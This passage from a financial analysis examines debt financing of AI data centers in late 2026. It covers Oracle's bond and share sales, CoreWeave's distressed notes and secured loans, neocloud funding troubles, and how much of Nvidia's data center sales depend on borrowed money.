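The delay first affects the lenders to Oracle's landlords. About $80 billion of project debt finances data centers that Oracle leases, and several of the Jupiter loans had fallen to between 89 and 91 cents on the dollar. An investor who pays 90 cents for a loan and is repaid in full after four years earns almost 3 percentage points a year on top of the interest, so investors seem seriously worried but do not seem to expect a default. According to 董, some of this debt consists of bank loans that are backed by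 15- to 19-year leases but will need refinancing between 2028 and 2032, when lenders will reassess Oracle's credit.

Oracle tried to settle the doubts about its funding that autumn. On 28 October it set a limit of $20 billion on new money from the capital markets through fiscal 2030, and it raised the full amount five days later. It sold $10 billion of shares at $116 each, 11% below the previous Friday's close, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). It also sold $10 billion of notes paying between 7% and 8.65%, which will cost about $777 million a year in interest. By comparison, CoreWeave, which has a junk rating, pays an effective rate of about 7% on the loan backed by Meta's contract.

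On 20 November Oracle said it had all the funding it needed for its contract with OpenAI. It expected positive free cash flow in the second half of fiscal 2028, which starts in December 2027. That left five quarters to fund after August 2026. If each had the same shortfall as the August quarter, Oracle would need $27 billion. It could roughly cover that with the November sale and what was left of the proceeds from another $20 billion of shares sold over the summer. Without customers' prepayments, it would need $84 billion.

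The claim is therefore believable only if customers and suppliers keep providing much of the money. Oracle said its vendor financing was in place and any further talks were optional, and didn't mention Apollo or Goldman Sachs. Vendor financing usually means that a supplier arranges the money or lets the buyer pay later, and Oracle could count a chip lease as vendor financing. The $20 billion limit is thus a poor guide to how much Oracle will end up owing.

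### Credit markets on 8 October

The price of insuring Oracle's debt for five years with a CDS rose about 10.5 basis points on Thursday 8 October to close at a record 261. SpaceX's reached 197 that week, up from about 181 before the reports of its $40 billion plan and about 110 in June. Broadcom's also closed at a record on Thursday, at 136. 金融界 puts the implied chance of default within five years at more than 20% for Oracle, about 16% for SpaceX and more than 7% for Nvidia.

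Companies with Oracle's rating have historically defaulted far less often than that, with a few percent defaulting over five years. The rating agencies may be slow to react, but CDS prices can also overshoot when many lenders want protection at once. A bank that has agreed to lend to Oracle or SpaceX may buy CDS until it sells the loan, which pushes up the price even if the bank's opinion of the borrower hasn't changed.

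金融界 similarly attributes the whole episode more to saturation than to worsening credit, since most of the large borrowers were profitable. Companies had already completed nine US investment-grade bond sales of $25 billion or more in 2026, the most ever. Saturation is the better explanation for Broadcom, but it doesn't fully explain Oracle's case, because a company with negative free cash flow needs new money to finish its projects, and higher borrowing costs can weaken its credit.

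The strain hadn't spread to large companies in general. Investment-grade borrowers paid an average of 80 basis points over Treasuries, about the same as in early September.

### Does AI borrowing crowd out other borrowers?

The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose above 5.3% in early October, the highest since 2002. Mark Malek, an investment chief quoted by The Straits Times, suggested that an investor who would normally buy a Treasury bond might choose a Microsoft bond instead, so the government has to pay more to attract buyers. Rich Privorotsky of Goldman Sachs argued that companies expecting returns of 20% to 30% on computing power will happily borrow at 8% or 9%, whereas a small business or a government can't.

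AI companies accounted for a growing share of bond sales. Bonds from hyperscalers, data centers and related projects came to at least $360 billion by early October, or 5.8% of all bonds sold worldwide, up from 1.9% in 2025. Chris Della Fave, who advises companies on raising money, puts AI's share of corporate bond issuance at 25%, up from 4% two years earlier.

But there were other reasons for yields to rise. The war against Iran and high energy prices had pushed up inflation, and investors want a higher yield when they expect inflation to reduce the value of what they are repaid. Hedge funds, which held 7% of all Treasuries at the end of 2025, had also cut their share. With roughly $30 trillion of Treasuries in the market, each percentage-point drop in that share left other investors with about $300 billion more to hold, an amount comparable to the AI bond sales.

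The borrowing is also probably too small to raise Treasury yields much. Budget economists often estimate that extra government debt worth 1% of GDP raises long-term interest rates by two or three basis points. AI-related borrowing of $500 billion is about 1.6% of US GDP. If it affected yields as government debt does, it would add perhaps three to five basis points to a yield of 5.3%. The effect would be larger if investors were already preparing for several more years of such borrowing. Goldman Sachs expects $1.2 trillion of it in 2027.

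A Treasury auction that week is also evidence against crowding out. The government paid 5.30%, the highest yield at such a sale since November 2000, but demand was strong enough to bring the yield 1.7 basis points below the market level just before the sale. That was the best result by that measure in more than a year, according to 许. The strong demand fits inflation as the main cause of high yields at least as well as it fits a shortage of buyers.

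The case is stronger for the weakest companies. Those rated CCC, near the bottom of the junk scale, paid about 1,000 basis points over Treasuries on 7 October, up 219 from three months earlier. Privorotsky saw this as a possible first sign that lenders were rationing money. But high interest rates hurt indebted companies whatever the cause of those rates, and technology businesses made up 39% of the distressed loans JPMorgan counted. Many of those businesses are software companies, which have more than $100 billion of debt to refinance and may be losing business to AI. That loss would hurt them however the chips were financed.

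AI companies seem to be crowding out one another more than other borrowers. Their borrowing costs rose with each new deal, while other investment-grade companies paid about the same margin over Treasuries as before. High Treasury yields add to the cost, accounting for more than 5 percentage points of the 7% or more that even Meta has had to offer. The investor Ray Dalio expects rising rates to end what he calls an AI bubble. If he is right, lenders should worry at least as much about how interest rates affect AI companies as about how AI companies' borrowing affects interest rates.

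### Who holds the debt

Bond funds and index funds own much of the public debt. An index fund generally buys bonds in proportion to how much each company owes, so it lends more to Oracle or SpaceX as they borrow more, whatever its managers think of AI. These investors can lose money even if no borrower defaults. SpaceX's bonds due in 2056 traded at about 85 cents on the dollar in October, four months after SpaceX sold them. Part of that loss came from higher Treasury yields, which lowered the prices of all long bonds.

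Fund losses would probably be widespread but small. The roughly $500 billion of new AI-related debt is about 5% of the US corporate bond market, which exceeds $10 trillion. If a fund had 5% of its money in such debt and the debt lost 15%, the fund would lose 0.75%. A downgrade to junk would hurt the price of Oracle's bonds more, because it would force many index funds to sell. Indexes commonly use the middle of three ratings, so a downgrade by S&P wouldn't force those sales if Moody's and Fitch kept Oracle at investment grade.

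Insurers are well suited to holding long-term AI debt because they often owe policyholders money decades from now and don't have to sell when prices fall. Much of their money reaches AI companies through private credit firms. Apollo, which owns a large life insurer, took part in the talks with Oracle and SpaceX and in Broadcom's talks over OpenAI's chips. Campbell's *Apollo Is Vastly Outspending the Neoclouds on AI Chips* presents the firm as a big new player in the AI race. If an insurer lends to all three companies through a firm like Apollo, all three borrowers depend on continued spending on AI. Steven Kohlenstein, a bond manager at T. Rowe Price, warned that market prices may not fully reflect this shared risk.

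Private credit funds are more exposed where they hold junior debt, as in the Anthropic financing. Their investors, including pension funds, wealthy individuals and insurers, would bear the losses. Those investors usually can't withdraw their money quickly, which gives a fund time to wait for a recovery, but they may not learn for months how much value the loans have lost.

Banks have less time because they hold deals they haven't finished selling and many of the loans to data center developers. If all $80 billion of the project debt behind Oracle's data centers fell 10% in value, lenders would lose $8 billion, which large banks could absorb if they had spread the debt among themselves. The greater danger for everyone else is that banks with unsold loans stop making new ones when an unfinished data center needs more money.

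A fall in share prices could have the same effect. In late September, the Bank of England still saw a risk of a steeper fall, according to The Straits Times, especially if doubts about AI's progress or adoption lowered the profits investors expected. AI labs sell shares to pay some of their computing bills, and Oracle had just raised $20 billion from shareholders. If investors no longer wanted those shares, the labs and Oracle would have to borrow more or build less.

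## Mid-October 2026: CoreWeave's bonds fall to distressed prices

CoreWeave has a much weaker credit rating than Oracle or SpaceX, and in the week after those early October deals its bonds fell much further than theirs. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) reports that notes sold in June at a yield of 9.675% yielded about 15% in the week to 16 October. These are probably the $1.25 billion of 9.625% notes due in 2032. The $2.75 billion of 9.75% notes that CoreWeave sold in April also fell.

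The table follows the larger bond issue and draws on MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026), KSL's *CoreWeave shares, bonds headed for steep weekly losses as AI borrowing concerns mount* and Burns.

| October | 9.75% notes and CDS | Shares and other news |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 12 | CDS at about 881 basis points, up from 547 at the end of June | |
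| Tuesday 13 | First of two days of heavy selling | |
| Wednesday 14 | 81 cents on the dollar, yield above 15% | US inflation higher than expected; CoreWeave shares fall 15.5% |
| Thursday 15 | Yield briefly above 16% | Shares recover 5.9% |
| Friday 16 | Down about 3 cents over the week | |
| Monday 19 | Back to about 83 cents | Goldman Sachs upgrades CoreWeave's shares |
| Tuesday 20 | 79.25 cents, yield of 15.97% | A Korean neocloud's shares fall 32% on their first day |

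Investors usually call a bond distressed when it yields at least 10 percentage points more than Treasuries. Ten-year Treasuries yielded about 5.2% that Wednesday, so CoreWeave's notes became distressed when their yield reached around 15%. S&P still rated the company B+, but Brian Therien, an analyst at Edward Jones, told MarketWatch that the bonds were trading more like triple-C debt.

Reports of the CDS price vary. Reuters' *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026) puts it at around 1,000 basis points on Thursday, while Axios gives a figure near 1,100. A 16 October Reuters report on private credit, quoted in Slashdot's *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), gives about 1,200. Dealers trade these contracts privately, so two data providers can show different prices on the same day. At 1,200 basis points, insuring $10 million of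 CoreWeave's debt costs $1.2 million a year.

Reuters translated the price into a nearly 63% chance of default within five years, up from about 30% a year earlier. That figure depends on how much creditors would recover in a default. At the 25% recovery S&P once estimated for CoreWeave's unsecured notes, a price of 1,000 basis points implies about a 51% chance of default, and 1,200 implies about 58%. Even 51% is unusually high for a company whose revenue had more than doubled in a year.

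### What set off the selling

Reports from that week differ on the cause. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, wrote that the trigger for Wednesday's selling was hard to identify, but they pointed to the inflation figure, which briefly pushed the ten-year Treasury yield above 5.30%. BCA Research, an investment research firm, blamed the same figure more firmly. Its analysts argued that rising interest rates hurt CoreWeave more than most tech companies because it is a heavily indebted bet on future demand for data centers.

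Inflation probably explains the timing of Wednesday's fall better than its size. Treasury yields reversed their rise by the end of the day, but CoreWeave's shares still closed down 15.5%. Over 13 and 14 October, AI-related junk bonds lost 25 basis points against Treasuries, while other junk bonds lost only 2, according to *AI信贷压力浮出水面* (张雅琦, 2026). A general fear of higher rates would have hit both groups. The CDS price, which mostly excludes changes in Treasury yields, also rose by at least 4.5 percentage points between June and mid-October. The notes' yield rose by about 6 points over roughly the same period, so most of the increase in yield must have come from doubts about CoreWeave.

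Edwards (2026), in *CoreWeave investor explains how the loss-making AI ‘neocloud’ provider will claw its way out*, links the drop in the shares to a post that Wednesday by the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya. The post can't have started the fall in the bonds, because it was a chart showing that their yield had already touched 15%. The same day, the Financial Times published an interview in which Brannin McBee, a co-founder of CoreWeave, said the company wanted to borrow more from insurers and called their capital "unlimited", which is unlikely to have reassured bondholders who feared that CoreWeave had borrowed too much.

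On 16 October the 2031 notes were heading for their fifth weekly loss in a row, so the decline had begun in mid-September, before news broke that Oracle had invoked force majeure at its New Mexico project. That news, confusion over OpenAI's revenue forecasts and a run of failed share sales then gave investors more reasons to sell. Doubts probably grew for a month before the inflation figure set off a rush to sell.

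### $35.6 billion or $50 billion of debt

CoreWeave reported $35.6 billion of debt as of 30 June. Reuters, citing data from LSEG, the London Stock Exchange's parent company, put its debt at about $50 billion in mid-October.

Most of the difference is probably new borrowing. Dina reports that the balance sheet for 30 September showed about $46.9 billion of debt, $11.3 billion more than in June. CoreWeave had sold $4.2 billion of convertible notes (bonds that investors can exchange for shares) and closed the $2.6 billion DDTL 5.5. Even if it drew that loan in full at once, at least $4.5 billion must have come from elsewhere, such as older loans it had not yet fully drawn.

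The remaining $3 billion may come from how LSEG counts debt. CoreWeave didn't publish its September balance sheet until 10 November, so LSEG presumably added up individual bonds and loans. That total can include the full agreed amount of a loan before the borrower has drawn all of it, and CoreWeave had $10 billion left to draw at the end of June.

Edwards reaches a similar figure, $52 billion, by adding $16.3 billion of operating lease liabilities to June's debt. That total is useful for judging what CoreWeave has promised to pay, but nearly a third of it is rent.

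### The third-quarter report

CoreWeave's results on 10 November gave investors their first detailed look at its finances since the sell-off. The June figures come from EconoTimes and Dina.

| | April to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.58bn | $3.66bn |
| Net interest expense | $640m | $846m |
| Interest as a share of revenue | 25% | 23% |
| Net loss | $626m | $709m |
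| Debt at the end | $35.6bn | $46.9bn |
| Contracted future revenue at the end | $104bn | $132.5bn |

CoreWeave spent 23% of its revenue on interest, about the same share as a year earlier, when it was much smaller and paid $310 million in interest on revenue of roughly $1.37 billion. Its interest bill will keep rising because it borrowed much of the money during the quarter and hasn't yet paid a full quarter's interest on it. If it paid the same average rate, about 8.2%, on the whole $46.9 billion, its next quarterly bill would be around $960 million.

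Operating income was $207 million, a quarter of what CoreWeave needed for interest. CoreWeave had more cash than that to pay with, because operating income is calculated after subtracting depreciation, which doesn't use cash in the quarter when a company records it. But CoreWeave spent cash to buy the chips, and will have to spend more to replace them when they are out of date.

CoreWeave spends much more on new equipment than on interest. It expects capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026 and revenue of $13 billion to $13.3 billion. Even if running the business cost nothing, the company would need about $25 billion from lenders, shareholders or customers paying in advance.

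Repaying old debt is less urgent. The final payment on DDTL 1.0, the 2023 loan, is due in March 2028, and the large debts from 2026 run into the next decade.

| Debt | Amount | Final payment | Price per $100, 20 to 22 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsecured 9.625% notes | $1.25bn | 2032 | $77.50 |
| Unsecured 9.75% notes | $2.75bn | 2031 | $79.25 |
| DDTL 5.5 | $2.6bn | 2031 | $97.75 to $98.75 |
| DDTL 4.0 (backed by Meta's contract) | $8.5bn | 2032 | $98.50 to $99.50 |
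| DDTL 5.0 | $3.1bn | 2031 | $99.00 to $99.50 |

Burns's prices for the secured loans are striking. DDTL 5.0 serves two customers without an investment-grade rating, and investors still valued it at about 99 cents. They evidently thought that CoreWeave could get into serious trouble and the lenders with a claim on its chips and contracts would still get nearly all their money back. (Part of the gap has a duller explanation. The rate on most of these loans moves with SOFR, so a general rise in interest rates hurts their price much less than that of a fixed-rate note.)

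The convertible notes, due in 2033, pay only 2.875% because investors can also profit if the shares rise. CoreWeave sold them in September, when that looked more likely.

### Why the next loan costs more

The fall in price didn't change the roughly $268 million a year that CoreWeave owes on its 2031 notes, but it raised the rate the company would have to offer on new ones. An investor who can buy an existing CoreWeave note yielding 15% has no reason to accept 10% on a new one with the same claim on the company. Borrowing $1 billion at 15% instead of 9.75% would cost CoreWeave an extra $52.5 million a year. David Royal, the investment chief at Thrivent, a financial services group, told MarketWatch that companies like this often borrow for fairly short periods, "but you can't refinance it at 15%."

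CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said in November that the company didn't intend to sell more unsecured debt at the parent level through 2027 at current yields. He projected less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt of any kind over that period. Borrowing $5 billion at 15% instead of 9.75% would add about $260 million a year in interest, which is substantial but small compared with an interest bill already running at $3.4 billion a year.

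The company would rely instead on loans to SPVs backed by customers' contracts. Early talks on the next such loan, $4.35 billion backed by Meta's contract, pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%, and CoreWeave closed it in early December. Within the same few weeks, lenders demanded about twice as high a yield to lend against CoreWeave's promise to pay as against Meta's.

Such loans rarely cover the full cost of the equipment. On $38 billion of purchases, CoreWeave has to find $3.8 billion if lenders advance 90%, as on the March loan backed by Meta, or $11.4 billion if they advance 70%, as on the August loan. It could once fill part of that gap with unsecured notes, but now it needs customers' prepayments or new shares. It expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months of its November report, roughly what it spends on equipment in a quarter. It had also set up a program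 to sell up to 35 million new shares, about 6% of those outstanding.

### Can the contracts repay the debt?

Evan Schlossman, a principal at the investment fund Neostellar Capital, argues that CoreWeave can repay its debts. At the end of June, customers had committed to pay it $103.7 billion for services it hadn't yet delivered, and it expected 41% of that by the end of 2028. Schlossman told Edwards that these are take-or-pay contracts with extremely creditworthy customers, and that Microsoft is highly unlikely to go bankrupt and fail to pay.

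Schlossman has a financial interest in being right, because Neostellar still holds part of the CoreWeave stake it bought for $25 million in 2024. But it sold 40% of the stake in 2025 at a gain of $15 million, so it seems to have recovered its original investment.

The arithmetic supports Schlossman, at least for the debt outstanding in June. The 41% of contracted revenue comes to about $42.5 billion over two and a half years. If running costs take 34% of revenue, as in early 2026, about $28 billion remains. Interest at the third-quarter pace would take $8.5 billion of that, leaving about $19.5 billion for overheads and principal. The debt is $35.6 billion, but the contracts would bring in another $61 billion after 2028, or about $40 billion after running costs, which should be enough to repay the rest.

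But CoreWeave can't collect most of this money until it has bought the chips and found data centers for them. It has to take on new debt to do that, so the contracts can repay its old debt only if it can borrow more at a tolerable interest rate. Between June and September, contracted revenue rose by $28.5 billion and debt by $11.3 billion, so contracted revenue per dollar of debt fell slightly, from $2.92 to $2.83.

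"Extremely creditworthy" is also too generous for the customers as a group. It fits Microsoft and Meta, but OpenAI, another of the largest customers, depends on investors to pay part of its bills. Three customers supplied 72% of CoreWeave's revenue in the second quarter.

George Schultze, who runs an asset manager specializing in distressed companies, told Burns that too much debt is one of the most important ingredients of a corporate failure and that CoreWeave's balance sheet is "Exhibit One". Once the company's existing debt yields 15% or more, he expects debt investors to stop funding its expansion, which would force it to raise equity. Schultze admits he is not an expert on neoclouds.

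The November report supports about half of Schultze's argument. CoreWeave did give up on unsecured notes and prepare to sell shares. Luke Yang, a stock analyst at Morningstar, considers selling shares the natural choice once debt costs this much, since the company had borrowed only because debt was cheaper than equity. But lenders with a claim on a good contract kept lending, which Schultze's argument doesn't account for. Goldman had upgraded CoreWeave on similar grounds, arguing that investors were overestimating what it would pay for future loans and underestimating what its computers would earn.

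Each new secured loan keeps CoreWeave growing but puts more lenders ahead of the unsecured noteholders. CoreWeave could keep financing chips at 7% for years while the notes stayed at distressed prices.

In the near term, a missed delivery looks more dangerous for CoreWeave than a missed repayment. If a data center opened late, CoreWeave would have to pay for the chips before it could bill the customer, and it could no longer quickly sell notes to cover the gap. Schlossman said a force majeure event was one of the few ways Microsoft could get out of its contracts.

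### Landlords with one tenant

CoreWeave rents many of its data centers, and the landlords borrow too. A landlord typically signs a long lease, sells bonds to pay for construction, and repays the bondholders from the rent. Seven of 20 junk-rated data center bonds reportedly depended on a single tenant. If that tenant is CoreWeave, the bondholders depend on its ability to pay rent, even though they did not lend to it.

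Bondholders of CoreWeave's landlords might be in a weaker position than CoreWeave's own lenders. US bankruptcy law lets a bankrupt tenant abandon a lease, and it caps the landlord's claim for future rent at one to three years' worth. If CoreWeave had 15 years left on a lease at $100 million a year, the landlord could claim roughly $225 million of the $1.5 billion in remaining rent. If unsecured creditors recovered 25 cents on the dollar, the landlord would get about $56 million. After that, the landlord's bondholders would depend on it finding another tenant.

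Another tenant may be fairly easy to find, because a finished building with a power connection is scarce. That probably explains why the landlords' bonds fell much less than CoreWeave's. 张雅琦 reports that a sample of junk-rated bonds for data center projects dropped from an average of 101.5 cents in June to 94.7 in October. An unfinished building is a worse prospect, since a new tenant can't use it and somebody still has to pay for the construction. (Nvidia has guaranteed some neoclouds' leases, which protects those landlords up to the limit of the guarantee.)

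Investors also began to read the leases and contracts more closely. 金融界 describes a hedge fund that turned down a data center deal because one party could leave if the project ran more than three months late. A lawyer who works on such financings had seen contracts that let customers leave after a 180-day delay. A take-or-pay contract with such a clause protects lenders only if the project finishes within the allowed delay. KKR was avoiding data centers in remote places, which would be hard to repurpose after the lease ended, and Carlyle had passed on several recent deals.

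By late October, at least 18 data center financings in the junk bond and leveraged loan markets had double-digit yields. New borrowers had to offer similar yields. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs were selling a $5 billion loan for Volta Infrastructure, another neocloud, and had to raise the interest rate and increase the discount until the loan yielded more than 11%.

### Firmus, Nscale and Nebius

Neoclouds trying to raise equity ran into trouble in the same weeks. Firmus, the Australian company whose rack purchases Nvidia has backstopped, began marketing a share sale in early October and shelved it within three days. Elice, the Korean company in the table of daily events, completed its sale after investors ordered almost 400 times the shares on offer at the top of the price range, but the shares lost almost a third of their value on the first day. Burns quotes a portfolio manager who thought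 news this small would hardly have mattered a few weeks earlier.

Microsoft canceled a data center deal in Britain on 19 October, which was more serious because it involved a customer. The cancellation cast doubt on the planned share sale of Nscale, a privately held neocloud with about $103 billion of contracts, most of them for data centers that weren't running yet. Goldman's index of neocloud shares fell 24.8% in the week of CoreWeave's slump.

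Firmus shows why a failed share sale matters to the rest of the chain. Up to $550 million of Firmus's prepayments for chips at an Indonesian site fall due by December, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). A company that can't sell shares has to borrow that money, and lenders will want to know where its equity will come from.

Nebius, a larger and stronger company, could still borrow, but only short-term. In August it had raised $5.75 billion from notes due in 2030 and 2034, paying 0.5% and 4.5%. By 25 October it had signed a 364-day, $3.5 billion bridge loan from Citi. A bridge loan funds a company until it can sell longer-term debt, and Citi's margin rises every 90 days to encourage Nebius to do that soon. Each half-point increase would cost Nebius $17.5 million a year.

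Nebius's bridge loan isn't a sign of distress by itself. Companies with sound finances routinely use bridge loans, and the junk bond market was quiet that month because investors were waiting for the result of the US midterm elections. But the loan falls due in 2027, while CoreWeave's notes don't mature until 2031. If yields on neocloud debt are still high in 2027, Nebius will have to refinance the whole $3.5 billion at those yields, sell shares or pay from its own cash.

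### Citadel Securities and Musk

The spread over Treasuries on investment-grade bonds as a whole rose by only about 3 basis points in the week of the sell-off, but Oracle's CDS climbed to a record 300 basis points. 张雅琦 adds that traders were buying protection on insurers and other financial companies, apparently because these hold so much AI debt. John Han, a portfolio manager at F/m Investments, told Reuters that the firm was reassessing its exposure to AI infrastructure. One of its index funds holds CoreWeave's unsecured notes.

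Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, warned clients in late October that even the tech giants could be drawn into the neoclouds' debt problems. Its analyst Tucker Roberts argued that neoclouds will need hyperscalers and chipmakers to support most of their future debt, through guarantees, long contracts or the expectation of a rescue. There might then be enough creditworthy companies backing the loans, but too few investors willing to take on more risk tied to those same few companies.

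The limits that funds and banks set for themselves make this plausible. A $10 billion fund that puts at most 2% into any one company's credit can hold $200 million of debt that depends on Meta. After that, it can't buy another loan backed by Meta's contract, however safe the loan is. 金融界 quotes a lending executive at a big European bank who was close to such a limit and needed up to five months to make room for new loans by selling existing ones. A survey by Willis Towers Watson, an insurance broker, found that some insurers that share these risks had reached or nearly reached their limits months earlier.

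Citadel Securities didn't forecast an imminent credit crunch, and tech giants raised tens of billions of dollars in the same week. Morgan Stanley's calculations suggest that the strongest of them could support much more debt. If the four hyperscalers rated around AA sold $400 billion of bonds at 7%, they would still earn 11.9 times their interest. If Oracle and SpaceX raised $120 billion at 8.5%, their earnings would fall from 4.0 to 1.8 times their interest. Roberts's warning therefore concerns who will hold the debt more than whether Microsoft or Meta could repay it.

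Elon Musk replied "yikes" on social media to the news of CoreWeave's 16% yield, and later warned that hundreds of neoclouds could fail as new financing dried up. He runs SpaceX, which competes with CoreWeave in renting out chips and would benefit if customers or lenders came to see neoclouds as unsafe. A general panic would also hurt SpaceX, because it needs the same lenders, but it has a better credit rating than CoreWeave and far more cash to wait one out.

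Gartner, a technology research firm that doesn't rent out chips, has made a similar forecast. It expects 80% of neoclouds to stop operating independently by 2030 because their revenue won't cover their costs. The 80% would include any neocloud that a rival buys, and lenders to those neoclouds might be repaid in full. Hundreds of small neoclouds could also disappear without much effect on Nvidia or credit markets if CoreWeave, Nebius and a few others owe most of the debt.

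### The price of the notes after October

CoreWeave's notes had recovered only a little by its November report. Dina wrote on 11 November that the 7% to 7.5% yield under discussion for the new secured loan was about half the yield on the junk bonds, which implies that the bonds yielded roughly 14% to 15%. At those yields, the 2031 notes would cost between 82 and 85 cents on the dollar, compared with 79.25 at the October low. Their price in early December is less certain. The $4.35 billion loan gave CoreWeave badly needed cash, which should help the notes, but it also gave another group of lenders first claim on payments from Meta.

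## Late October 2026: how much chip demand depends on borrowing

Buyers who needed to borrow to pay for their chips probably accounted for between a sixth and two-fifths of Nvidia's data center sales in the quarter to 25 October. The range is wide because Nvidia doesn't publish a list of who ends up with its chips. If lenders turned those buyers away, Nvidia would lose only part of these sales, because companies with more cash would buy some of the chips, at least while chips are scarce.

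### Morgan Stanley's $1.6 trillion

In October, Nicholas Lentini's team at Morgan Stanley estimated that hyperscalers and neoclouds would invest $1.58 trillion in AI computing in 2027, about 60% more than in 2026, according to 张雅琦. The figure includes $195 billion of data center leases, which companies leave out of their capital spending guidance because they pay for a leased building over many years. Oracle has the largest share of these leases, $57.2 billion.

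Morgan Stanley expects about 65% of the $1.58 trillion to become revenue for S&P 500 companies, with about two-thirds of that going to Nvidia. This works out to roughly $685 billion for Nvidia. Its data center sales in the October quarter were $107.6 billion, an annual rate of $430 billion, so it would have to sell almost 60% more than that in 2027 to reach $685 billion.

Much of the money would have to come from lenders. In Morgan Stanley's forecast, the gap between spending and cash flow is widest in 2027. Hyperscalers had already sold about $255 billion of unsecured bonds in 2026, about 30% of their expected capital spending for the year. As recently as July, Fortune (2026) gave an expected total of $175 billion for the five largest.

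How much more a company can borrow depends partly on its interest coverage, which is its yearly earnings before interest and tax divided by its yearly interest bill. Some analysts also leave depreciation out of costs, which makes the ratio higher. A company with a ratio below 1 has to pay some of its interest from a source other than these earnings.

Oracle and SpaceX have a combined ratio of earnings to interest of about 4.0. Morgan Stanley calculates that it would fall to 1.8 if they funded their share of the 2027 spending with $120 billion of bonds. At 8.5%, close to the highest rate on the notes Oracle sold in November, the bonds would add $10.2 billion of interest a year. Assuming earnings stay the same, the two ratios imply that the companies earn about $33 billion a year and already pay a little over $8 billion of interest, so the new interest would take 31% of their earnings.

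For Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, the same arithmetic with a 7% rate gives earnings of about $544 billion. Interest on even $400 billion of new bonds would equal 5% of those earnings, which fits Morgan Stanley's view that these four companies are barely sensitive to borrowing costs.

The calculation understates Oracle's and SpaceX's ability to cover their interest, because it leaves out what the chips they buy should eventually earn. But the interest starts before the chips bring in any rent. With earnings at 1.8 times interest, a fall of more than 44% would leave the companies earning less than the interest they owe.

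Two other Morgan Stanley strategists, Vishwanath Tirupattur and Vishwas Patkar, expect the four largest hyperscalers to keep to their spending plans and lower-rated companies to cut back if they have to. They think weaker borrowers will turn to loans secured by specific assets, sometimes with a stronger company's support, according to EconoTimes' *Lower-Rated AI Firms May Rely More on Secured Financing* (2026). CoreWeave's move from unsecured notes to loans backed by Meta's contract fits that forecast.

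If Oracle and SpaceX couldn't sell the $120 billion of bonds and cut their spending by the same amount, Nvidia might lose $52 billion to $84 billion of orders in 2027. The loss would be at the low end if Nvidia receives 43 cents of each dollar the two companies spend, and at the high end if it receives 70 cents. The lost orders would be 8% to 12% of the $685 billion if nobody else bought the chips.

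Morgan Stanley is optimistic that the investment will pay off. It estimates that companies renting out GPUs can earn 25% to 40% a year on the money they invest and make 60 to 70 cents of operating profit on each extra dollar of revenue. At those returns, even borrowing at 15% would be worthwhile.

CoreWeave's results so far are far from Morgan Stanley's figures. In early 2026 it had 66 cents of each dollar of revenue left after direct running costs but before depreciation, and in the third quarter its operating profit was less than 6 cents per dollar. This is partly because it pays for new sites before they bring in rent. A hyperscaler with its own buildings and cheaper power might come closer, but it also has the least need to borrow.

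### Which buyers need to borrow

In the October quarter, Nvidia's data center sales were $60.1 billion to hyperscale customers and $47.5 billion to AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

The second group, which includes the neoclouds, increased its purchases by 195% in a year. That growth rate implies that it bought about $16 billion of equipment in the same quarter of 2025, or 31% of Nvidia's data center sales. By October 2026 its share was 44%, and it had accounted for more than half of the increase in those sales. Nvidia therefore now depends more on the group that contains the weakest borrowers among its customers, though the group presumably also includes governments and large companies that pay from their own budgets.

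Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta could pay for most of their chips without borrowing. Their capital spending used up nearly all their operating cash flow in 2026, but they also hold cash and could cut payouts to shareholders. They borrow because it is cheap for them. They will be less able to do without borrowing in 2027, and even these four might have to trim their plans if they couldn't sell bonds.

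SpaceX could also pay for the chips it received that quarter, since it had far more cash than debt at the end of September. But it had raised much of that cash by selling shares and bonds in June, so its finances that quarter don't show how it would fare after two years without new funding.

CoreWeave, at the other extreme, has very little money left for new equipment after running costs, interest and scheduled debt repayments. IO Fund criticized this weakness in June.

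Oracle falls in between. Its existing business brings in a lot of cash, but its capital spending is greater still.

Nvidia also discloses how much its largest direct customers buy, but a direct customer is often a manufacturer that builds servers for somebody else. The disclosures are therefore a good guide to who owes Nvidia money, but they often don't identify who borrowed to buy the chips.

### The arithmetic

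To avoid counting the same chips several times, the estimate below counts each chip once, under the company that buys it, and ignores whoever rents it afterwards. When CoreWeave buys a rack of chips for Meta, for example, Nvidia makes one sale, but the loan counts toward total AI debt, the bond that paid for the building may too, and Meta's promise to rent the rack counts toward CoreWeave's contracted revenue. The estimate also leaves out custom chips, such as those that Broadcom's financing will buy for Anthropic.

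CoreWeave's expected capital spending for 2026 averages about $9.5 billion a quarter. Perhaps 50% to 70% of that goes to Nvidia. That share is higher than the 43% Morgan Stanley's figures imply for the whole industry, because CoreWeave rents many of its data centers and doesn't design its own chips. The same range seems reasonable for Oracle.

Oracle needs outside money only for spending that its operating cash flow doesn't cover. In the quarter to August, that shortfall was $5.4 billion, or $16.8 billion without customers' prepayments. The low estimate counts the prepayments as Oracle's own cash, while the high estimate excludes them because AI labs might stop paying in advance if they had trouble raising money.

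| Buyer | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 50% of $9.5bn = $4.8bn | 70% of $9.5bn = $6.7bn |
| Oracle | 50% of $5.4bn = $2.7bn | 70% of $16.8bn = $11.8bn |
| Rest of the AI cloud, industrial and enterprise group | 25% of $42.7bn = $10.7bn | 60% of $40.8bn = $24.5bn |
| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $0 | $0 |
| Total | $18.2bn | $43.0bn |
| Share of $107.6bn | 17% | 40% |

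The third row is the weakest part of the estimate and makes up more than half of the total. It covers Nebius, Nscale, Lambda and dozens of smaller neoclouds, along with SpaceX, governments and ordinary companies. The 25% and 60% are guesses about how much of the group's buying depends on loans, because Nvidia doesn't break the group down further.

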